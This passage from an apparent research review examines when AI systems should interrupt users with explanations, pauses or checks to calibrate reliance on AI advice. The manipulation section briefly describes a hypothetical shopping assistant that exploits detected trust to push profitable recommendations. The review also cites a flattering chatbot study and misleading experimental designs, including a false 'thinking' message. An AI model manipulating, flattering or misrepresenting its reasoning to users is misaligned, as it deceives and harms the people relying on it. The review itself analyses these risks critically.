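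The experiment could not have shown a time saving, because every group with AI advice had the same average time. The 10-second condition was also a deadline, whereas ordinary targeted forcing slows people down on some cases without rushing them on the others.

### Predicting whether a signal will help

A trigger may work better if it accounts for how the person is likely to respond. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) tested this with images of distorted letters. For each image, people chose whether to type the letters themselves or leave them to an AI that was right about half the time. Before they chose, the software could show them the AI's confidence.

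The software first showed an initial group of 151 people the confidence figure on a random selection of images, from none to all of them. The researchers used these records to train a model that predicted whether a person would hand the next image to the AI, with and without the figure. The software then showed the figure when the model predicted that this would bring the person's chance of using the AI closer to the AI's chance of success.

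For one image, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The model predicted a 65.7% chance that the person would hand the image over to the AI if they saw the confidence figure, and a 34.9% chance if they didn't. The software showed the figure because that brought the predicted chance of handing over to within about 20 percentage points of the AI's chance of success, compared with about 51 points without it.

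A new group of 52 people used this system. The number of figures made little difference to their choices, whereas people's choices had become worse with random timing as the figures became rarer. Targeted forcing is supposed to produce this pattern, and the difference between chosen and random timing was statistically significant.

But a confidence figure does not make anyone stop and think, so the result may not apply to forcing. Fukuchi and Yamada also recruited the two groups separately, and measured the burden only by counting how often the figure appeared. Their score measured whether people chose the AI when it would succeed, even though those people might have read the letters correctly themselves.

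### Using trust as a trigger

*Adjust for Trust*, by Srinivasan and Thomason, provides the most direct comparison of an intervention used selectively with the same intervention used every time. They tested laypeople on school science questions with two options and doctors on diagnoses with four. Most conditions had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. Each person worked through 30 problems in the same way:

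1. They answered without help.
2. They saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could change their own answer.
3. They learned the correct answer.
4. They rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

Everyone had to answer first, so even the group with no intervention faced a form of cognitive forcing every time. The experiments therefore test whether and when to add another intervention to that step.

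Laypeople used either a well-calibrated AI that was right 71% of the time or an overconfident one that was right 64% of the time. Doctors used only the calibrated one. Without advice, laypeople were right 67% of the time and doctors 74%.

Srinivasan and Thomason first looked at how trust affected people's decisions when their initial answer differed from the AI's. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. Across the three settings, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. However, the researchers calculated this correlation after averaging the results at each trust level, which hides much of the variation between people and questions.

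They then set the trigger to fire on the next problem if a person's trust was below 5 or above 8. Because the software chose the simulated AI's mistakes at random, trust could not predict whether the next answer would be wrong, so the trigger's hit rate equals its false-alarm rate on average. The trigger can help only by firing when people respond better to the intervention. For example, *g* may be higher when trust is high, because people accept more errors then.

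### Explanations for and against the AI's answer

When trust was low, people saw a short explanation, written by the language model GPT-4o, that supported the AI's answer. They couldn't make a final decision until 15 seconds after the advice appeared. At these moments, under-reliance was 13% to 31% lower than with no intervention, and accuracy was 10% to 19% higher. Most of these improvements were statistically significant.

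Showing the explanation on every problem was less helpful. It made doctors less accurate, and it increased underreliance among laypeople with the calibrated AI when their trust was low. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw an explanation every time stopped trusting the explanations because many were misleading.

When trust was high, people instead saw a counter-explanation, which still recommended the AI's answer but gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. This resembles the kind of cognitive forcing that makes people consider an alternative, although here they don't have to think of all the objections themselves. Compared with no intervention, overreliance was 10% to 23% lower and accuracy was 8% to 20% higher, and all the differences were significant.

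Showing counter-explanations every time was generally less effective than showing them selectively. With the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they never did. The researchers combined the two selective interventions, showing support when trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high. Across all the disagreements, this gave higher accuracy than either alone, for both laypeople and doctors using the calibrated AI.

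These results favour targeting, but the evidence that selective explanations beat constant ones is weaker than it looks because the significance tests compared selective explanations only with no intervention. No group received randomly timed explanations either, so people may have done better simply because they saw fewer of them.

The comparison also uses moments of extreme trust, and the interventions can change who reaches them. Someone who sees reasons for doubt on every problem may rarely rate their trust above 8. Those who still do may be unusually trusting, which would make constant counter-explanations look less effective than they are. People who often had extreme trust counted more heavily in the results. Averaging each person's results first gave similar trends, but most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough data on over- or underreliance at extreme trust.

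### Ten-second pauses

Another experiment tested a forced pause alone on laypeople using the calibrated AI. When their trust was above 8, they had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer before making a final decision. The pause reduced overreliance and improved accuracy at those moments.

Srinivasan and Thomason conclude that forcing is particularly useful when trust is high. The experiment can't establish this, because no group had to pause on every problem and no group had to pause when their trust was moderate. A pause might have worked just as well at other times.

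They also tried a pause for people with low trust, who saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the answer appeared. The pause did not improve accuracy or make people's reliance on the AI more appropriate.

Pausing on all 30 problems would have added up to five minutes to a task that normally took about 15. Pausing on fewer problems would almost certainly save some of that time. But Srinivasan and Thomason did not report how long people took in each condition, how much effort they made or how annoying they found the interventions.

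### A test with a real language model

The last experiment replaced the simulated AI with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. Thirty people received explanations chosen according to their trust, and 30 received none.

| | No intervention | Explanations based on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when trust was below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Underreliance when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
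| Overreliance when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |

This shows that the explanations can help even when researchers don't control the AI's mistakes. No group saw explanations every time, so the study couldn't test whether selective explanations are better than constant ones.

The model's uncertainty may also have contributed. The model worked through each question ten times, and its most common answer became the advice. The software took each counter-explanation from an attempt that had reached the other answer, so it had nothing to show when all ten attempts gave the same answer. People therefore saw counter-explanations only when their trust was high and the model's answers had also varied. This made the trigger partly dependent on uncertainty.

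### Detecting trust without asking

Most software does not ask people how much they trust it after every decision, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from earlier interactions. One of their five methods keeps a running score between −1 and 1:

new score = *r* × (1 if the AI was right, −1 if it was wrong) + (1 − *r*) × old score

The value of *r* controls how much the latest result affects the score. With *r* = 0.2 and a starting score of 0, a correct answer raises the score to 0.2. A wrong answer then lowers it to −0.04 (−0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2).

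The researchers measured how well each method identified extreme trust using F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged moments when trust really was extreme, and recall is the share of extreme moments that the method flagged. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best F1 scores among the five methods were 0.495 for detecting high trust and 0.500 for detecting low trust. A method that flags half of the high-trust moments, and is right half the time when it flags one, has an F1 of 0.5. A trigger based on these estimates would therefore often interrupt people who don't need it and miss many who do.

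Even these results depended on the running score, which uses whether the AI was right on each earlier question. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that people and software rarely get such immediate feedback in practice.

Asking people directly to rate their trust is more practical. In a separate check, people who gave ratings were about as accurate as people who didn't (61.9% against 60.2%), so the question did not seem to change their decisions much. But answering it after every decision is another interruption, and if people noticed that a rating of 9 led to a pause, they could avoid the pause by choosing 8.

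High trust is sometimes justified. If the AI is much more accurate than the user, making the user doubt it could do more harm than good. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future triggers could compare the user's trust with the AI's actual reliability and consider the confidence of both the user and the AI.

### Could a model of trust help manipulate people?

Software that can detect when people are least sceptical could mislead them at those moments. For example, a shopping assistant could save its most profitable recommendations for customers who had stopped questioning its advice. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using trust models to manipulate people, misrepresent what the AI believes or cause distress. They recommend telling users that the system is estimating their trust.

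Some of the researchers' own interventions show how easily a helpful design can mislead people. The message that the AI was thinking was false, since it did no extra reasoning. In the diagnosis task, they also told GPT-4o to argue convincingly for each possible diagnosis, even one it did not believe was correct. A doctor who rightly doubted the AI could therefore have seen a persuasive case for the wrong condition. The patients were synthetic, but the same design could be dangerous in a hospital.

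Supporting explanations push people towards the AI's answer whether it is right or wrong. A pause is safer in this respect because it does not favour any answer. A company that earns more when people accept its advice would have a reason to show supporting explanations to sceptical customers, and less reason to make trusting customers pause. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that liability could have the opposite effect, since the maker of a medical assistant may worry more about doctors accepting its mistakes.

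A system that explains selectively also sometimes withholds its reasoning because a user's trust is moderate. Letting users open the explanation whenever they want would reduce this problem but would weaken the system's control over when they see it.

### Time, effort and preferences

Recent trials that measured time or preferences have mostly compared selective interruptions with few or none, so it is hard to tell how much effort targeting saves. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. An early mistake can ruin everything that follows, but confirming every step is tedious, so their software chose when to ask for confirmation by minimising the expected total time. It calculated this from the chance that each step was correct and the time needed to check the work, find a mistake and redo the later steps.

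In the main study, 48 people supervised simulated agents that were shopping, editing images or playing a cooking game. They used both the chosen checkpoints and a single check at the end.

| | Check at the end | Chosen checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 265 seconds | 229 seconds |
| People who preferred it | 7 | 39 |

The checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer when it came late. Most people (63%) thought the checkpoints reduced their mental burden, and 77% disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted the task.

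However, every task in the time comparison contained a mistake, and checkpoints can't save time on a task without one. If they added about 12 seconds to a task without a mistake, as they did when the mistake came late, they would save time overall only if more than about a quarter of tasks contained a mistake. The researchers assumed that roughly two thirds of tasks would go wrong, so a more reliable agent would need fewer checkpoints.

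No group in the study confirmed every step, and Zhou and colleagues tested other schedules only in simulations. In a preliminary study, eight people checked every step of one task, and one said they would rather do the work themselves than check that often.

People's preferences for checks did not always match the agents' reliability. Some wanted few checks on grocery shopping because it seemed trivial, but agents often failed at it. A schedule that saves time could therefore annoy people, so a trial needs to measure both time saved and annoyance.

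Targeting can save more effort when the step is burdensome. Chen and Gero found that many of their chatbot frictions, applied at every turn, created a higher overall workload than writing without AI. One person already knew what they wanted to argue and was frustrated that the chatbot kept asking questions instead of providing supporting information. Removing such steps when people don't need them could save a lot of effort. Ghosh and colleagues report that asking people to identify an assumption did not increase cognitive load, so using a step like that less often would save some time but perhaps little mental effort.

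Adding a small step can also change behaviour without improving accuracy. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, gave 100 people multiple-choice questions and a button that revealed a language model's answer. One group had to click a second button to see the answer on topics where they had done better than the model in a short quiz. The second button reminded them of both scores. This group asked for the model's answer significantly less often, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

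The trigger could work in a real product because it needs only the quiz results and the model's average score on each topic. But with just five quiz questions per topic, the software would often misjudge people's ability. Someone who would normally get 60% right has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four out of five. Collins and colleagues did not test a version that required the extra click on every topic, and they did not measure workload.

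Research on payments gives some evidence that targeting can prevent needless effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compared a fixed bonus for solving cases without relying on the AI with a bonus that varied. Both significantly reduced reliance, including on cases where people were better than the AI. But some people solved cases themselves even when they agreed with the AI, just to get the money. This was most common with the fixed bonus, which people could earn however confident the AI was. A forcing step on every case could waste effort in a similar way, but it doesn't reward people for unnecessary work, so the comparison is only suggestive.

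### How the main studies compare

The term "selective friction" covers very different designs. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), for example, uses it for a yellow flag that people can ignore, shown on uncertain predictions. The table therefore lists the step that people actually encountered.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to all four conditions (no forcing, forcing every time, targeted forcing, and random forcing at the same rate as targeted forcing) and measured accuracy, time, effort and annoyance.

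| Study | Trigger | Step | Comparison groups | Did the trigger use information unavailable in practice? | Effort or annoyance measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adjust for Trust*, explanations | Self-reported trust below 5 or above 8 | Explanation for or against the AI's answer | No explanation; explanation every time | Partly: ratings followed immediate feedback on every answer | No |
| *Adjust for Trust*, pauses | Self-reported trust below 5 or above 8 | 10-second wait | No added wait | Partly, for the same reason | No |
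| Rastogi and colleagues | AI confidence below 75% | More time on the question | Same time every time; random times; no AI | No | No |
| Fukuchi and Yamada | Predicted effect on the person's choice | Display of the AI's confidence | Random displays, from none to every time | No, but it needed records from earlier users | No |
| Ma and colleagues, 2023 | Person likelier than the AI to be right | Answer first | No AI; AI confidence shown; both estimates shown; advice hidden | No, but it needed similar past cases with known answers | Yes, complexity |
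| Buçinca and colleagues, 2024 | Learned policy | Advice on demand, explanation alone or no help | Advice and explanation every time; explanation alone every time; random help | Yes, whether the AI was right | Yes, mental demand |
| Swaroop and colleagues, 2025 | Type of user, difficulty and AI certainty | Answer first or no advice | Advice at once; random mix; other group's policy | Yes, whether the AI was wrong | Yes, effort |
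| Zhou and colleagues | Expected time saved | Confirmation of an agent's work | One check at the end | No, but the researchers fixed the error rates in advance | Yes, burden and preference |
| Collins and colleagues | Person beats the model in a quiz | Extra click to see the answer | No extra click | No | No |

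## What happens on the cases where nothing interrupts the user?

The calculations so far assume that a forcing step changes only the decisions where it appears. In the worked example, the imperfect trigger added about 2 correct decisions per 100 meals, assuming people handled the 70 uninterrupted meals as they would have without it. But the same person makes all 100 decisions, and the interruptions may change how much they trust the AI on those 70 meals.

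Even a small change in how people handle uninterrupted cases would matter, because most cases are uninterrupted. The AI is right on 60 of those 70 meals. If the interruptions made people more suspicious in general, and their accuracy on those 60 fell by 3.5 percentage points, the whole gain from interrupting would disappear.

If people became more trusting instead, they would do better on the 60 cases where the AI is right and worse on the 10 where it is wrong. In the meal task this would probably help overall, because people who faced no forcing rarely caught the AI's errors. In a task where people normally catch half of the AI's errors, it could lead to up to 5 more wrong decisions on those 10 cases. The trigger has already missed these errors, many of which the AI makes with high confidence, so only the user can still catch them.

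### The scarcity effect

People seem to follow advice more when they see it less often. Noti and Chen called this the scarcity effect. In their experiment, people made estimates about criminal defendants, and selective advice led to better estimates than constant advice. The scarcity effect appeared among the 200 people who saw the algorithm's estimate on randomly chosen cases. Some of them saw more advice than others by chance, so the researchers could check whether those who saw less responded to it more strongly.

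They measured the response in two ways. One was how often people switched to exactly the algorithm's estimate when their own had been different. The other was the advice's influence:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (algorithm's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who moves from 20% to 50% after seeing an estimate of 60% has an influence score of 0.75. People who saw advice more often tended to switch less (r = −0.23) and to be influenced less (r = −0.29). These correlations are modest, accounting for about 5% and 8% of the variation between people.

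The gap between groups was much larger. People switched to the algorithm's estimate 68% of the time when they saw it on random cases, but only 31% of the time when they always saw it. Noti and Chen say the scarcity effect is strong enough to explain this gap if the trend continues up to constant advice. That is a long extrapolation, since the random group saw advice on only about a third of cases. Noti and Chen acknowledge that other factors could also have contributed. They suspect that people get used to frequent advice and value rare advice more, but they did not test this.

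The effect is most relevant to systems that hide doubtful answers, because hiding some advice makes the rest scarcer. Users might then follow the remaining advice more readily, including errors the system failed to hide. The evidence is mixed. In the financial-advice experiment described earlier, withholding some advice made only the self-rated experts more likely to accept the rest.

With targeted forcing, the advice is always available and interruptions become rare. The 2024 alien-puzzle experiments by Swaroop and colleagues come closer to this situation. One group got a random mix of puzzles. They saw the advice immediately on some (the uninterrupted cases), had to answer before seeing it on others, and got no advice on the rest.

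Without a timer, people in this group overrelied on the advice for those puzzles significantly more than people who saw the advice immediately on every puzzle. They also spent less time on them (60 seconds versus 76), a marginal difference. Cognitive forcing on some cases may therefore make people less careful on the others. But the mix also included puzzles with no advice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of forcing from the effect of scarcer advice.

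The difference disappeared when people worked under a timer. Time pressure had already raised overreliance among people who always saw the advice immediately, and Swaroop and colleagues suggest that scarcity did not raise it further. They think scarcity might still have a smaller effect under milder time pressure.

### When silence looks like approval

Users who notice that a forcing step appears on doubtful answers may conclude that the other answers are safe. This is partly correct. In the worked example, the AI is right on 75% of all meals but on 86% of the uninterrupted ones (60 out of 70). The problem comes when people overestimate the trigger. If the false-alarm rate is 20%, their confidence in an uninterrupted answer should depend on the hit rate they assume:

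| Hit rate the user assumes | Chance that an uninterrupted answer is right |
|---|---|
| 20% (no better than random) | 75% |
| 60% (the true figure) | 86% |
| 90% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% |

Someone who believes the trigger catches 90% of errors will expect 1 in 25 uninterrupted answers to be wrong, but the real figure is 1 in 7.

The closest direct evidence comes from warnings on false news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argue that a missing warning is ambiguous, because fact-checkers may have approved the headline or never looked at it. They show mathematically that someone who updates their beliefs rationally should find headlines without warnings more credible once other headlines carry warnings.

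In the first experiment, 5,271 people each rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some people, half of the false headlines carried a note saying that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the false headlines with warnings 0.187 on average, compared with 0.220 for false headlines when no headlines had warnings. But when only half of the false headlines had warnings, the average rating of the other half rose to 0.229. The rise was small, but the large sample made it statistically significant. Of those asked about headlines without warnings, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified them.

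The second experiment used a much more obvious label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. The stamp appeared on 12 of the 16 false headlines. When no headlines were stamped, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some were stamped, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the false headlines without a stamp.

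The warnings still did more good than harm, reducing the number of false headlines each person would share from about 4.8 to 3.4. But by the same figures, warnings on less than about a third of the false headlines would have increased the total. The real threshold is probably lower, since people would presumably read less into a missing warning if warnings were rare. A trigger that catches few of the AI's errors could have a similar problem.

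A forcing step doesn't judge whether an output is correct, so users may read less into its absence than into the absence of a "FALSE" stamp. Someone who has to wait ten seconds might not realise that the AI's uncertainty caused the delay. Users are more likely to assume that an uninterrupted output is reliable if the interface explains why it interrupts them.

#### Evidence from AI uncertainty displays

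No experiment seems to have isolated how people treat AI answers that lack a warning when other answers have one. In a related study, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI-written answers, half of them wrong. People could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, and each of the others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlights on uncertain words.

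The highlights raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and the increase did not depend significantly on whether the AI was right. The scores for each reasoning step did not affect agreement, but people who saw them clicked links on 32% of questions instead of 56% and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

One possible explanation is that people treated everything without a strong warning as already checked, but Villavicencio and colleagues did not compare how people treated marked and unmarked parts of an answer. They suggest that the step-by-step display was clear enough for people to judge reliability without looking elsewhere. The display may also have helped people choose what to check, since they searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong (34%) as when it was right (16%).

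### When doubt spreads

Interruptions can also make people use the AI less on cases where it would help them. Collins and colleagues found signs of this in their experiment with an extra click. The language model's accuracy differed greatly between the four topics, partly because the researchers had deliberately made it worse on two of them:

| Topic | Model's approximate accuracy | People who faced the extra click (out of 53) |
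|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30% | 49 |
| US foreign policy | 30% | 42 |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 |
| Biology | 90% | 0 |

No one did better than the model in the biology quiz, so the extra click never appeared in that subject. People in this group still asked for the model's biology answers significantly less often than the 47 people in the comparison group.

Collins and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reminding people that they had beaten the model on one topic may have led them to think that the model was weak in general, or that they were good at everything. Participants' later estimates fit both explanations, but the differences between groups are within the margin of error. For biology, people in the extra-click group expected the model to get 55% right, compared with 60% in the comparison group, and expected to get 48% right themselves, compared with 40%. Both groups greatly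 underestimated the model, even though they had learned after each question whether any answer they had seen from it was right.

Both groups got 67% of the biology questions right, even though one group asked for fewer answers from a model that is right 90% of the time. People may have skipped the model's help mainly on questions they could already answer, as several said. The experiment was also so small that it could easily have missed a drop in accuracy of ten percentage points.

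Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, which gave people extra time on doubtful questions, suggests the same. Agreement with the AI's *confident* answers fell by about four points, which is close to the fall that would cancel the trigger's gain in the meal example.

So interruptions could make people trust the AI either more or less on other cases, and the message shown with the interruption may partly determine which. Telling people that the AI is bad at mathematics gives them a reason to doubt it on other subjects, while telling them that one answer is doubtful may suggest that the others are fine. A delay with no message gives them neither signal. This explanation would fit the results so far, but nobody has compared these messages directly.

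### Habits that last

People also learn how to use an AI from the kind of help they get early on, and may keep those habits when the help changes. In an exploratory analysis of their 2025 experiments, Swaroop and colleagues looked at how often light reliers accepted second-best medicines and how often they accepted wrong ones. Someone who accepts many second-best medicines but few wrong ones is probably checking that the AI's suggestion works but not looking for a better one. Someone who rejects both is probably ignoring the AI.

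In the first experiment, people spent ten minutes with a random mix of help before their policy changed. Afterwards, those who relied lightly on the AI accepted 58% of its second-best suggestions and 22% of its wrong ones. These rates were similar under every new policy, so most of these people seem to have learned to check the advice and kept doing so.

In the second experiment, some light reliers switched after about six minutes from a random mix to their own group's policy, which mostly showed the advice at once. Those who stayed with the random mix accepted 18% of wrong suggestions, while those who switched accepted 41%. Some of those who switched checked the AI, some ignored it and some accepted nearly everything. Those who ignored it were much slower, which helps explain why the personalised policy slowed light reliers down.

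This suggests that a few extra minutes of varied help, including some forcing, could teach people to check advice that arrives without interruption. But the evidence is weak, because the people compared came from two experiments that also differed in other ways. Both experiments used a timer, so the result does not directly contradict the greater overreliance that the 2024 study found without one.

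Noti and Chen also found a benefit on cases without advice. With selective advice, 62% of people's first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's, compared with 58% with constant advice and 52% with none. People with constant advice also copied the algorithm, which never estimated a risk of zero. They almost stopped making that estimate, although people were unusually accurate when they made it. People with selective advice kept making it. However, their first estimates improved much less when judged against what the defendants actually did.

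#### A model of growing dependence

Over months or years, relying on an AI could also erode the skill people need to catch its mistakes. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this with two quantities that affect each other. A person's skill, *s*, runs from 0 to 1, and *q* is the share of tasks they leave to the AI, whose own skill is *a*. The two change over time at these rates:

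change in *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *q*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*qs*]

change in *q* = κ*q*(1 − *q*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first equation, skill grows with practice and fades without it, and Δ controls how quickly it fades. In the second, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse, and κ controls how quickly they adjust.

When *q* responds to performance, skill no longer settles at a single level, as it would if *q* were fixed. The person either becomes fully skilled and stops delegating, or delegates everything and loses the skill. If the person and the AI both start with a skill of 0.5 and Δ is 2, the dividing line between these outcomes is *q* = 1/3. Someone who starts by delegating 30% of tasks improves, overtakes the AI and delegates less and less, while someone who starts at 40% gets worse, falls behind the AI and delegates more and more.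 If both skills were 0.8, the dividing line would be only 11%, because a better AI is harder to overtake.

Small differences in early habits can therefore have large effects later (path dependence). A forcing step that makes people work out an answer might count as practice and keep them on the safer side of the line. But a trigger that rarely fires might give them too little practice if they leave all the uninterrupted cases to the AI. Huang and Vishnoi did not include forcing in their model or fit the model to data from real people, so it shows what could happen but not how likely that is.

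### Possible remedies

Pennycook and colleagues tested whether labelling some headlines "TRUE" and others "FALSE" would counter the implied truth effect. The added "TRUE" labels made it clear that nobody had checked the unlabelled headlines. People were slightly less willing to share these unlabelled headlines than when no headlines had labels, and the warnings on false headlines worked as well as they did without the "TRUE" labels.

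This remedy would be hard to use with an uncertainty trigger, which normally scores every answer and leaves none unchecked. Labelling high-confidence answers as reliable would also label the AI's confident errors as reliable. A "not assessed" label could still be useful when a case is unlike the ones developers tested the trigger on.

Designers could also explain how the trigger works, but that may not be enough. In the second news experiment, the researchers told people that headlines without a "FALSE" stamp included both true and unchecked ones, and the implied truth effect still appeared. A specific figure might work better, such as telling users that 1 in 7 answers without an interruption is wrong. Nobody appears to have tested this with cognitive forcing.

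General warnings about AI seem to do little to help people judge individual answers. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that messages about the risks of health chatbots lowered people's trust in the chatbots but did not change how confident they were in deciding when to rely on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Explicit warnings changed how they saw the chatbot but had little effect on its influence on them.

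Designers could also add a few forcing steps at random, so that users can't predict them. This might keep people alert, and Swaroop and colleagues note that airport baggage screening uses planted tests for that purpose. It is unknown whether random forcing steps make people more careful between interruptions.

Adding steps at random would leave uninterrupted answers just as likely to be right. If the steps appeared on a tenth of the 70 uninterrupted meals, they would fall on about 6 correct answers and 1 wrong one, leaving 54 correct answers out of 63, which is still 86%. Users would have as much reason as before to trust uninterrupted answers, but slightly less reason to take each interruption seriously. At the usual rates of help and harm, the extra steps would lead to about 0.1 fewer correct decisions per 100 meals. That is a small loss if they make people more alert or help developers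 find errors that the trigger misses.

Making users stop and think often at first, then gradually less often, might build a habit of checking, unless it caused alert fatigue first. Swaroop and colleagues recommend that systems track the kinds of help each person has already had, which would at least let a learned policy account for these effects.

Whatever remedy designers choose, they need to measure errors on uninterrupted cases separately and compare them with errors on the same kinds of case in a group that is never interrupted. This takes a lot of data. Suppose people normally accept 64% of the AI's errors, and the trigger raises this to 74% on uninterrupted cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, designers would need about 330 wrong answers in each group. If the AI is wrong in 1 case out of 7, that means about 2,300 uninterrupted cases per group, and more if each person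 contributes many decisions. To identify the wrong answers, designers would also need either cases with known answers or experts to check a random sample.
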